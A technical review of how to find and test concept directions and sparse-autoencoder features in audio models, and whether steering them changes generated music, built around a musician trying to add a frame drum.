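Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pre-trained Audio Embeddings to Common Effects*, measured how strongly such properties affect OpenL3, PANNs and CLAP, three networks that represent audio but don't generate it. They took short music excerpts and changed the level, removed high frequencies, added reverberation or reduced the bit depth, each at a range of strengths. For level and reverberation, every network's output contained a direction that closely tracked the effect's strength, with squared rank correlations of 0.89 or more.

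Each excerpt moved in a somewhat different direction, and removing a single estimated direction from every vector rarely made instrument classifiers more robust. Where removing the average shift helped, AUC rose by only 0.003 to 0.01, and in other cases it fell by as much. Matching the room and level in the recordings themselves seems safer than correcting for them afterwards.

A confound can also affect the scoring. *Exploring How Audio Effects Alter Emotion with Foundation Models* (2025) reports large, structured shifts in CLAP's output under delay, chorus and distortion. If the musician scores generated audio by its CLAP similarity to the five clips, audio with a similar room sound may therefore score higher even if the drum is wrong.

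File compression in a model's training data can also affect how it represents a clip. *A Study on Robustness to Perturbations for Representations of Environmental Sound* (2022) found that OpenL3's output changed surprisingly much when a filter removed high frequencies. OpenL3 was trained to match sounds to video images, and the study suggests that it learned to use missing high frequencies as a shortcut for finding images with visible artefacts, since heavily compressed videos tend to have both.

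Silence is another cue that is easy to overlook. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021) examined a collection of real and fake speech in which the length of the silence around the words was a strong clue to whether a clip was real. Recorded silence also contains faint noise from the room and the microphone, so trimming it to the same length in every clip removes only part of the problem.

Clips of the same instrument can contain different sounds depending on their genre. Wang, Richard and McFee (2023), in *Transfer Learning and Bias Correction with Pre-trained Audio Embeddings*, trained instrument classifiers on one labelled collection and tested them on another. With OpenL3, average AUC was 7 to 13 percentage points lower than when testing on the same collection, and the organ classifiers did especially badly. Both collections labelled their organ clips correctly, but the clips in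 one were all pop, rock, jazz or blues, so they probably contained electric organs, while those in the other were mostly classical, which suggests pipe organs.

Wang and colleagues also computed a direction that separates the two collections and measured its cosine with each instrument's direction. The musician can do the same with a room direction, computed from recordings of other instruments in two rooms. A large cosine suggests a confound, but a small one doesn't rule it out. OpenL3 lost the most accuracy across collections, even though its instrument directions weren't the most closely aligned with the collection direction.

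Labels can be confounded too. *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (2023) discusses a collection of ballroom music whose labels could refer to the rhythm, the type of dance or the strict tempo that the dance requires, so a classifier that gets the labels right may only be measuring tempo.

Some checks don't need new recordings. *On Evaluation Validity in Music Autotagging* (2014) altered music without changing whether anyone was singing, yet the measured performance of singing detectors changed a lot. The detectors had probably learned something that merely accompanied singing in the training data. The musician can similarly turn the drum clips down, filter them slightly or save them as low-quality MP3s. If any of these changes moves the score as much as removing the drum does, the direction isn't specific to the drum.

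Muting one part at a time can show whether the clips point to an accompanying instrument instead of the intended sound. *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020) tested this on a classifier for guitar and piano, with drums as a deliberate confound. When the classifier mistook piano with drums for guitar, the method identified the drums as the most important part in over 99 percent of cases.

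### The comparison set decides what the direction means

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept activation vectors* that researchers choose the comparison set rather arbitrarily, although it determines the difference in means as much as the concept clips do.

Suppose the drum's activations are the sum of four perpendicular shifts: one of length 12 for music as opposed to speech, one of 8 for percussion, one of 5 for drums, and one of 3 for whatever distinguishes this frame drum from other drums. A shift cancels if the comparison recordings also have it.

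| Compared with | Largest part of the direction | Cosine with that part | Cosine with this drum's own part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Music | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Piano music | Percussion | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Shakers and cymbals | Drums | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Other drums | This frame drum | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These figures don't include random error, which with five clips would reduce the last cosine from 1.00 to about 0.15. Finding this particular drum requires a narrow comparison set, but that alone isn't enough.

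The direction also points away from whatever the comparison set contains. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found that the CAV for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green" in networks that classify pictures of coloured shapes. Similarly, a frame-drum direction built against piano music partly means "less piano". A varied comparison set spreads this effect over many sounds.

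In a test on photographs of skin lesions, Nicolson and colleagues kept the concept examples the same and changed only the comparison images. With random images, CAVs for medical features were right 50 to 65 percent of the time. With images that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to 60 to 75 percent, but the CAVs for opposite features, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were often more similar to each other than to any others. They suspect this happened because the opposite features shared a comparison set, and they didn't trust the CAVs made with either kind of comparison image.

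That suspicion has a geometric basis. If three averages are equally far apart, the directions from one to the other two have a cosine of 0.5, even if those two have nothing in common. Before concluding that the frame drum resembles a tambourine, the musician should compute directions for a few unrelated sounds against the same comparison set to see what cosines are normal.

### Matched pairs

Ideally, the two sets of clips would differ only in the drum. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) makes the same point about language models, where contrasting prompts often also differ in length, wording or format. When *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* builds directions from prompts, it combines each attribute with 50 base descriptions, such as "a jazz piece", and uses the same descriptions on both sides of the contrast.

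One way to pair recordings is to use the same mix with and without the drum. Comparing the two cancels the room, the genre and the other instruments, but not the attacks, extra loudness or busier rhythm that any drum would add, so it probably locates drums in general. Comparing the drum with another drum playing the same notes also cancels what any drum would add. The musician can make such pairs by playing each pattern on both drums in the same place, with the same microphone and level.

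Pairs can also reduce random error. Let ρ be the share of the variance between clips that the two halves of a pair have in common. With n pairs, the squared error is 2(1 − ρ) d s²/n, compared with d s²/n for n unpaired drum clips and a very large comparison set. Pairs are more precise only if ρ is above 0.5. At ρ = 0.9, five pairs are as precise as 25 unpaired clips, and the cosine in the example above rises from 0.15 to 0.31.

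Pairing clips with and without a sound can introduce a new confound. For their steering experiments, Koo and colleagues mixed each instrument track into a randomly chosen backing that lacked the instrument. This breaks the link between instrument and genre, but the added track will often clash with the backing in key or tempo. Their examples without the instrument were ordinary excerpts with no such clash, so a probe could learn to detect the clash instead of the instrument. Mixing a different, randomly chosen instrument into those examples would make the two sets more alike.

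If the musician has only finished mixes, source-separation software can extract the drums. This software is usually judged by its signal-to-distortion ratio, which compares the separated part with the true one. In *Beyond SDR*, Ding (2026) tested four separators on 50 songs whose original drum tracks were available. The three newer ones mostly preserved the timing of the strokes, but each changed their shape differently. Two separators with almost identical signal-to-distortion ratios differed by a factor of two in how much they altered the steepness of the attacks. Another changed the variation in loudness by 4.1 dB, compared with 1.8 dB for the best. Changes to the shape of the strokes are especially harmful when the intended sound is a drum with a distinctive papery attack.

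The parts that remain after separation can have artefacts too. *Music Separation Enhancement with Generative Modeling* (2022) shows an older separator adding high-frequency noise to a bass part and another separator removing many of its upper harmonics. If only the drumless half of each pair went through a separator, the direction will include the difference between processed and unprocessed audio. To avoid this, the musician can use the separated backing in both halves and add a clean recording of the frame drum to one of them. Both halves then contain the same backing artefacts and any remaining trace of the old drums.

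Synthetic pairs match perfectly, but they may be too simple to represent real recordings. A sampler can play the same notes on two drums, but it may repeat identical strokes, and the clips have no room sound unless reverberation is added. McCallum and Grierson found that RAVE's neurons tracked pitch and tempo much more closely in synthetic sounds than in real recordings, so the musician should test a direction found from synthetic pairs on real recordings.

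### ConceptCaps

In *ConceptCaps*, Sienkiewicz, Neumann and Modrzejewski (2026) address this problem by generating many labelled examples. They argue that CAV scores become unreliable when the examples are noisy, sparse or poorly defined, because nobody can tell how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the labels. Studies are also hard to compare when each defines its concepts differently.

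If labelling errors are random, and a share q₊ of the concept clips lack the concept while a share q₋ of the comparison clips contain it, the expected difference in means is (1 − q₊ − q₋) a. These errors shorten the direction, which makes it more vulnerable to random error, but they don't turn it towards something else. Errors that follow a pattern do turn it. For example, if annotators label every dry hand drum a frame drum, the direction will partly represent dryness.

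To build the collection, Sienkiewicz and colleagues started with the 5,521 human-written captions in MusicCaps and kept 1,890 with clear tags from at least three categories, such as genre, mood and instrument. They then trained a small network on which of 200 attributes tend to occur together, so it could generate new combinations without contradictions such as "quiet death metal". A language model turned each combination into a caption, and MusicGen turned the caption into a 30-second clip. This produced 21,433 clips, or 178 hours of audio.

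Measured by CLAP, the clips matched their captions better on average than those in LP-MusicCaps, a larger collection with machine-written captions. Sienkiewicz and colleagues also used the clips to build CAVs for a network that classifies genres with 80 percent accuracy. Acoustic guitar scored about 0.9 for country, where 1 means that moving along the CAV always makes the network more likely to predict the genre. Slow tempo scored about 0.8 for classical music and low for metal.

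These results are plausible, but the paper doesn't compare them with CAVs from noisier examples, so it doesn't test its main argument. The collection also deliberately preserves correlations between attributes. If acoustic guitar usually comes with folk music, the guitar CAV may partly represent folk, which could also explain a high score for country. The labels describe what MusicGen was supposed to produce, which isn't always what it produced. Clips with vocal tags, for example, contain no voices.

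The musician could still use ConceptCaps to practise the method or choose a layer, but it would be a poor comparison set for five real recordings because all its clips are generated.

### Balanced clips and entangled models

*Beyond Genre* (Gebhardt, Kuhle and Bektur, 2025) gives a good example of how to control a known confound. The researchers tested whether four networks that represent audio link genres to the singer's gender or language. A CAV for female singers could easily pick up pop and miss metal, because more women sing pop than metal. They therefore took equal numbers of tracks with and without a female singer within each genre, used at most 50 of each for training, and repeated the training 500 times on different subsets.

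The study then measured how many of each genre's tracks fell on the "female" side of the boundary. Since the test tracks were balanced too, an unbiased model should put about half of them there. In MERT, one of the four models tested, the share was far below half for metal, rock and hip-hop and above half for soul and R&B. The share for classical music was also well below half, but it was above half in the other three. All four models received the same balanced clips, so the disagreement probably comes from the models and not the data.

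Balancing only works for properties that someone has labelled. As Gebhardt and colleagues note, jazz with female singers may also differ in its arrangements. The musician can balance drum clips by room and tempo but may not think of the weather, which changes the tension of the drumskin.

Gebhardt and colleagues also tried to correct a hip-hop CAV by mixing in the CAV for female singers. The share of men among the top-ranked hip-hop tracks fell steadily as they mixed in more of it. This is a weak test, because with enough mixing the CAV just ranks tracks by the singer's gender. A better test would also check whether the mixed CAV still detects hip-hop.

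Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled if it also gives higher scores to examples of a second concept. They trained networks on three versions of their shape pictures and compared the CAVs for "red" and "triangle". The CAVs showed no positive similarity when colour and shape were independent, and a small similarity when only triangles could be red. When red and triangle always occurred together, the CAVs were nearly as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

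This can lead to wrong explanations. In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" seemed to matter for recognising striped triangles. But the network made no errors on the 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so it probably wasn't relying on colour.

In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found similar overlaps in photographs of celebrities, where the CAVs for "beard" and "necktie" pointed in similar directions. They adjusted all the CAVs together, with a penalty for any pair that wasn't perpendicular. The CAVs became almost perpendicular and still detected their concepts nearly as well as before. If the penalty were too strong, however, the method would return arbitrary perpendicular directions.

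For a single unwanted direction u of length 1, the musician can subtract the overlap directly:

v′ = v − (v · u) u.

This makes sense if u represents the room, but less so if u represents a property of the drum itself, such as brightness.

### Telling three failures apart

A disappointing direction can have three causes. The clips may be confounded, the model may mix the drum with something else, or the model may not represent this drum at all. New clips solve only the first problem, so it's worth finding out which one applies.

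To test for confounded clips, the musician can record two drums in two rooms and score all four combinations with the original direction. The average scores might look like this:

| | Original room | Another room |
|---|---|---|
| This frame drum | 10 | 4 |
| Another frame drum | 7 | 1 |

Changing the room lowers the score by 6 and changing the drum lowers it by 3, so the direction responds twice as strongly to the room. The same comparison works for any confound the musician can vary, such as the microphone or the tempo.

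The next step is to build a new direction from equal numbers of clips for all four combinations, then repeat the test with fresh recordings. If the room no longer affects the score, the original clips were confounded. If it still does, the model probably represents this drum and the room along overlapping directions. Running the same clips through a second model is a useful check, for the reason Gebhardt and colleagues give. If the overlap appears in only one model, the clips alone can't explain it.

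The hardest case to establish is that the model doesn't represent the drum. The musician can build a direction from some matched pairs, then test whether it picks out the frame drum in ten new pairs. A direction with no information about the drum has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. If the musician searches 48 layers, at least one will do this by chance only about 1 time in 20. With five new pairs, one or two of the 48 layers would be expected to get all five right by chance.

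If no layer does better than guessing, the musician needs a control test, such as telling a snare drum from a tom with the same number of pairs. If that test also fails, the problem is more likely the method or the number of clips. If it succeeds, the model may not represent this particular drum, which wouldn't be surprising for a rare instrument. Koo and colleagues suggest that MusicGen's weaker recognition of guitar and piano may come from an imbalance in its training data.

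Even when a probe clearly fails to find a concept, the result applies only to that kind of probe. Gebhardt and colleagues caution that a concept may be present in a form that a linear classifier can't fully capture. A nonlinear probe could look for it, but it would need many more than five recordings of the drum.

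## Does changing what was found change the generated sound?

Even if the direction picks out the frame drum in new recordings, in other rooms and against other drums, the musician still needs to know whether it affects what the model generates.

### Adding, removing and a random vector

The simplest test adds the direction. With v scaled to length 1, the musician replaces each activation vector h at the chosen layer with

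h′ = h + α L v,

where L is the typical length of h at that layer and α is the strength. The prompt shouldn't mention a drum, and the unsteered version for comparison should use the same prompt and random seed. In MusicGen, even a tiny change can alter one token and send the rest of the piece elsewhere, so the test needs several seeds.

For the opposite test, the musician needs a prompt or an opening that reliably produces the drum. Subtracting everything along v can overshoot. If v · h averages 10 with the drum and 6 without it, reducing it to 0 takes the model further from normal than the drum did. It's safer to reset it to its usual value m:

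h′ = h − (v · h − m) v.

An SAE feature allows the same kind of edit. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, change one feature's strength in a language model and then add back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that its errors don't affect the output. If zⱼ is the feature's current strength, s the new one and uⱼ the feature's vector, the whole procedure reduces to

h′ = h + (s − zⱼ) uⱼ,

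and s = 0 removes the feature.

Any large enough disturbance changes the audio, and clicks or bursts of noise can sound like percussion, so the musician should repeat each test with a random vector of the same length as v and the same seed. In 2,048 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with v, so it contains almost none of the drum. But this control is lenient, because real recordings differ mainly along a few directions that a random vector mostly misses. For a stricter control, the musician can split the comparison recordings into two random groups, subtract one group's average from the other's, and scale the result to the same length.

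| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Adding v brings in the drum, and the control doesn't | The direction is enough to produce the drum from that layer |
| Adding v or the control brings in percussion | The disturbance is responsible, whatever its direction |
| Removing v takes the drum away, and an equally large random change doesn't | The model relies on something along v, perhaps only the sharp attack |
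| Adding works but removing doesn't | The model has other ways to produce the drum |
| Removing works but adding doesn't | The drum also needs something that v doesn't supply |
| Neither works | The layer or strength is wrong, or the activations only respond to the drum |

The two tests can easily give different results. In Stable Audio 3, Spanio and Rodà could make music sound sweeter or sourer, but removing either direction had little effect. Perhaps the unsteered music contained little sweetness or sourness to remove.

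### Features that respond and features that produce

An activation that tracks past strokes can respond to every one of them without causing the model to generate another. Raising it may affect later layers as if a stroke had just ended, and what usually follows a stroke might be silence.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example of this in Gemma 2, a language model. One SAE feature responded to the word "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature hardly responded to words about hair, but amplifying it moderately produced coherent sentences about hair.

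They gave every feature two scores. Both start from the 20 tokens (words or parts of words) that the feature's vector would promote most if it fed directly into the model's output. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature while the model processed a neutral phrase, "In my experience,". They then took the highest-ranked token on the list and calculated

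(1 − r/V) p,

where r is its rank among all V tokens in the vocabulary and p is its probability. The score is the increase in this value over the unsteered model.

Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third tended to have high output scores. Few features scored high on both. When Arad and colleagues discarded the roughly 60 percent of features with output scores below 0.01, the average number of listed tokens in a short steered text rose to about 1, from between 0.5 and 0.6. Discarding the same number of features at random made no difference. The test is somewhat circular because the output score and the success measure use the same list of tokens.

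The output score doesn't transfer directly to MusicGen, because a single EnCodec token has no meaning a person could recognise. The musician can instead amplify each shortlisted feature, generate a few seconds of audio and compare the result with the drum clips. Testing twenty features with four prompts and three seeds would produce 240 short clips.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026), another study of language models, uses a first filter that needs less computation. The filter measures how much amplifying a feature changes the next-token probabilities, regardless of which tokens are affected, and discards features with almost no effect. This would also work in MusicGen, but it shows only that a feature has some effect. Even after this filter, between 2.7 and 46 percent of the features, depending on the model and layer, did not respond at any of the strengths tested.

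Choosing only the features that score highest on the clips may also leave out useful ones. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that this way of choosing features is not the best for steering language models, and that features with vectors close to a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well. The musician could also try features whose vectors have high cosine similarity with the drum direction, even if they rank lower on the clips.

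### Steering MusicGen with its own features

Singh and colleagues tested 1,071 feature and dictionary combinations in the large MusicGen. They gave the model the prompt "Simple melody" and added each feature's vector at the highest strength the feature reached on its own top examples. A feature passed if the steered clip was closer to those examples, as measured by CLAP, than the unsteered clip with the same seed.

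| Layer | Passed, k = 32 | Passed, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 44 of 149 (30%) | 96 of 408 (24%) |
| 36 | 39 of 135 (29%) | 46 of 131 (35%) |
| 46 | 16 of 71 (23%) | 27 of 177 (15%) |

Overall, a quarter of the features passed. This is hard to interpret without a pass rate for random vectors to compare it with. If steering changed the audio randomly but harmlessly, about half the clips might move closer to the examples by luck. If full strength usually damages the audio, far fewer would move closer. The features that failed might also have worked at a lower strength, which the test didn't include.

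The listening study included a random control. Ten people each heard ten sets of clips. Each set had an example of the target sound and three candidates: an unsteered clip, one steered with the SAE, and one steered with a random vector of the same length. Listeners matched the SAE-steered clip to the target in 66 of 100 trials and chose each of the other two 17 times. The random vector did no better than no steering, which is good evidence that the direction of the change matters and not just its size.

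The features came from the 50 most steerable, about 5 percent of those tested. A feature that merely responds to the musician's five clips would probably do worse on average. But the study used CLAP to select the 50 and people to judge the result, which confirms that CLAP had detected changes people could hear.

The musician can run the same test with a friend as the listener. With three candidates per set, a listener who guesses will get at least 8 out of 12 right only about 2 percent of the time. The clips should use seeds that were not used to choose the feature or its strength.

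### Nine concepts in ACE-Step

Adding a piano is of little use if the rest of the piece changes beyond recognition. The benchmark in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* therefore measures both how much closer the audio gets to a description such as "a piano song" (alignment) and how close it stays to the unsteered version (preservation). Raising the steering strength usually improves alignment but reduces preservation. A method's score is the area under the curve of one plotted against the other, so a method scores well if it adds a lot of piano for a given amount of change.

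The nine concepts were piano, violin, acoustic versus electric guitar, mood, tempo, the singer's gender, rapping versus singing, jazz versus rock, and classical versus electronic music. For each, the researchers steered 100 prompts at 15 strengths in each direction. They set the highest strength so that it changed the audio about as much as using a different prompt would.

They compared difference-in-means vectors, sparse vectors (the AUSteer method) and sums of SAE features. They had located layers 7 and 8 by patching, and tested the first two kinds of vector both there and in every layer. They had trained SAEs only for those two layers. CLAP and MuQ both measured alignment:

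| Vector | All layers, MuQ / CLAP | Layers 7 and 8, MuQ / CLAP |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.075 / 0.046 | 0.104 / 0.065 |
| Sparse | 0.081 / 0.058 | 0.096 / 0.063 |
| SAE features | not tested | 0.118 / 0.070 |

Switching partway through generation to a prompt that names the concept scored 0.084 and 0.049. Training a small set of weights for each concept scored 0.086 and 0.067.

Restricting the change to two layers clearly helped the difference in means. The SAE vectors' lead is less convincing because the standard errors on the MuQ scores are almost 0.02. The researchers also tried 36 combinations of feature counts for each concept on separate prompts and kept the best, whereas the difference in means had no comparable setting to tune. The winning SAE vectors combined several features. The piano vector used 5 from layer 7 and 20 from layer 8, and the mood vector used 510 in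 total.

Listeners gave the three kinds of vector similar scores. In 32 sessions covering piano, female vocals and tempo, they rated 1,279 clips from 1 to 5 for how seamlessly the concept had been added. In layers 7 and 8, the difference-in-means vectors averaged 3.32, the sparse vectors 3.24 and the SAE vectors 3.22. When listeners compared two versions of the difference-in-means vectors, they preferred the two-layer version in 47 percent of comparisons and the all-layer version in 15 percent, and the rest were ties.

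A further test steered every layer except the ones located by patching. These are average MuQ scores for the difference in means on piano, tempo, mood and female vocals:

| Model | All layers | Located layers only | All other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE-Step | 0.055 | 0.083 | 0.021 |
| AudioLDM2 | 0.149 | 0.406 | 0.031 |
| Stable Audio Open | 0.310 | 0.334 | 0.158 |

In AudioLDM2, steering had almost no effect when it left out the located layers. In Stable Audio Open, steering only the other layers still gave about half the score, and for piano, steering all layers worked slightly better than steering only the located ones. A musician who uses Stable Audio 3, a later model from the same family, probably shouldn't assume that two or three layers are enough.

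All of these vectors came from prompts, so the benchmark doesn't show how well a vector derived from recordings would work in the same cross-attention layers.

### When the score rises and the audio gets worse

The taste directions from Spanio and Rodà did come from recordings. The aim was to raise the taste predictor's score, and three other measures checked the result. CLAP compared each clip with a phrase such as "sour-tasting music". Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) compared the steered clips as a group with the unsteered ones and rose as the two diverged. Audio drift measured how far each clip had moved from its unsteered version. Each row below averages 36 clips, and the first two measures are changes from the unsteered audio:

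| Taste | Strength | Taste predictor | CLAP | FAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | 0.1 | +0.075 | +1.05 | 73 |
| Sweet | 0.3 | +0.119 | +2.11 | 515 |
| Sweet | 0.7 | +0.056 | −1.16 | 933 |
| Sour | 0.1 | +0.419 | +1.77 | 561 |
| Sour | 0.15 | +0.522 | −0.63 | 985 |

Someone who relied on the taste predictor would choose a strength of 0.15 for sourness. At that strength, the CLAP score was already below that of the unsteered music, and FAD had nearly doubled. At a strength of 1, the output was close to noise, but the predictor still rated it as intensely sour. The predictor is also least accurate for sourness, where its correlation with people's ratings is only 0.59, compared with 0.82 for sweetness.

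Spanio and Rodà count an effect as genuine only if the predictor and CLAP scores rise together while the audio stays reasonably close to the original. By this standard, they could steer sweetness, sourness and bitterness, but not saltiness or spiciness. But these judgments depend heavily on CLAP. At a strength of 0.1, the bitterness direction had an FAD of 836, higher than for some settings they rejected.

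The predictor also misled them about which layers to steer. They steered each of the smaller model's 20 blocks separately at a strength of 0.15 and ranked the blocks by the predictor's score. The final block ranked first for sour, bitter, salty and spicy. The other measures did not support this ranking, because most of the final block's apparent success came from degraded audio. Steering worked better in blocks 14 to 17.

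Yet the same final block made music sourer at a strength of 0.1, and the effect held on ten new prompts. Ranking all the blocks at one strength was probably part of the problem, because a strength that is moderate for one block can be destructive for another. It would be fairer to compare blocks at the same distance from the unsteered audio, as in the ACE-Step benchmark.

For the musician, the obvious automatic measure is CLAP similarity to the five drum clips. If the musician also uses that score to choose the layer, feature and strength, the selection will favour any change that raises the score, even one that just damages the audio. The evaluation should therefore include at least one measure not used for those choices, such as a drum detector trained on other recordings, along with a measure of distance from the unsteered clip.

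Spanio and Rodà also used a clip-based version of CLAP to compare the output with the music that people had rated highest for each taste. For sourness, the clip-based result was positive at 0.1 and negative from 0.3, while the phrase-based result was already negative at 0.15. They treat these results as showing the same boundary, but the clip-based check seems to have been more lenient.

CLAP is sometimes more reliable. The ACE-Step researchers compared its scores with a measure of spectral brightness for mood, the rate of note onsets for tempo, and a classifier for the singer's gender. As the steering strength changed, CLAP's average scores correlated with all three at 0.96 or higher. But the strengths tested stayed within the limit set by a change of prompt. An automatic judge can work well in that range and fail beyond it, so its best score shouldn't determine the steering strength.

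The safe range may be especially narrow for a direction found from five clips. In the earlier example, such a direction had a cosine similarity of 0.44 with the true direction. A step of 0.15 along it would move the activations by 0.07 towards the drum and by 0.13 in irrelevant directions. The audio could start to degrade before the drum became audible.

Steering late in generation can be gentler than steering early. Stable Audio 3 generates audio in eight passes, and Spanio and Rodà compared steering sourness in the first four with steering it in the last four. The predictor's gain was almost the same (0.530 early and 0.515 late), but the CLAP score fell by 4.26 with early steering and rose by 0.80 with late steering. They suggest that early passes set the overall structure and later ones shape the timbre. If so, late steering might work for changing a drum's papery finish, while adding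 a new drum part might require steering from an earlier pass.

Another option is to amplify what is already there:

h′ = h + β (v · h) v.

With β = 1, amplification matched the strongest usable effect on sourness while the CLAP score stayed positive. It had no effect on sweetness because the music had too little of the sweetness direction to amplify. For the same reason, it might bring out a frame drum that the model is already generating but probably couldn't add one to a piano piece.

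No listening study has tested the taste directions yet, so people may disagree with all four measures. The automatic part is quick to repeat. It uses 36 unsteered clips and 36 clips for each of three vectors (the drum direction and two controls) at each of five strengths, for a total of 576. Generating them would take a little over a minute on a consumer graphics card, at the speed Spanio and Rodà report for ten-second clips from the smaller model.

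### Are SAEs useful when the sound is already known?

The musician already knows which sound to look for, so it isn't clear what an SAE adds to a difference in means. Singh and colleagues, whose main goal was discovery, cite *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, a 2025 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues.

Most of the evidence on this question comes from language models. The strongest case against SAEs is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which compared methods on 500 concepts at each of four sites in two Gemma 2 models. The methods that learn from examples had 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. To evaluate steering, a language model gave each generated text three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,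 so a text that gets zero on any of them gets zero overall.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

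Choosing the SAE feature that best detected the concept in labelled examples greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. A musician who ranks features by their response to five clips is choosing in much the same way. The linear probe detected concepts about as well as the difference in means but steered less than half as well, which fits the earlier distinction between a detector and a shift.

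Arad and colleagues reply that the features were badly chosen. On the 9-billion-parameter model, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. These are improvements by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to the scores in AxBench, not to the unfiltered features in their own runs.

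Each concept in the benchmark came with one feature, so filtering out a feature also removes its concept, and the higher average covers only the concepts that remain. The filter helps predict which features will steer, but if the frame drum's feature fails, the filter doesn't supply a better one.

Jørgensen and Hansen blame the labels instead. They matched features to Stack Exchange tags that had at least 50 posts and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. On several forums, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA's added weights, but not as well as prompts. Adding an output-score filter helped only modestly. This suggests that a good match to labelled examples can be enough for steering, which seems to contradict AxBench.

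AxBench, however, requires a feature for every concept on a fixed list, while Jørgensen and Hansen start from all the features and keep the concepts that match best. The musician has one fixed concept and five clips, so AxBench is the closer comparison.

The best audio evidence is the ACE-Step benchmark, where SAE vectors scored slightly higher than the difference in means on the automatic measures and slightly lower with listeners. Steering also beat switching prompts on this benchmark, unlike in AxBench, but the ACE-Step score is higher when the output stays close to the original piece, and AxBench's score doesn't take this into account. If the musician doesn't mind getting a new piece, typing "frame drum" in the prompt is still the first thing to try.

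The difference in means is the better starting point for controlling a known sound, since it needs no dictionary and performs about as well as an SAE in audio. An SAE can still help if adding the drum direction also makes everything sound like the original room. The musician can use it to split the direction into features, leave out the one that responds to reverberation, and generate the clip again with the same seed.
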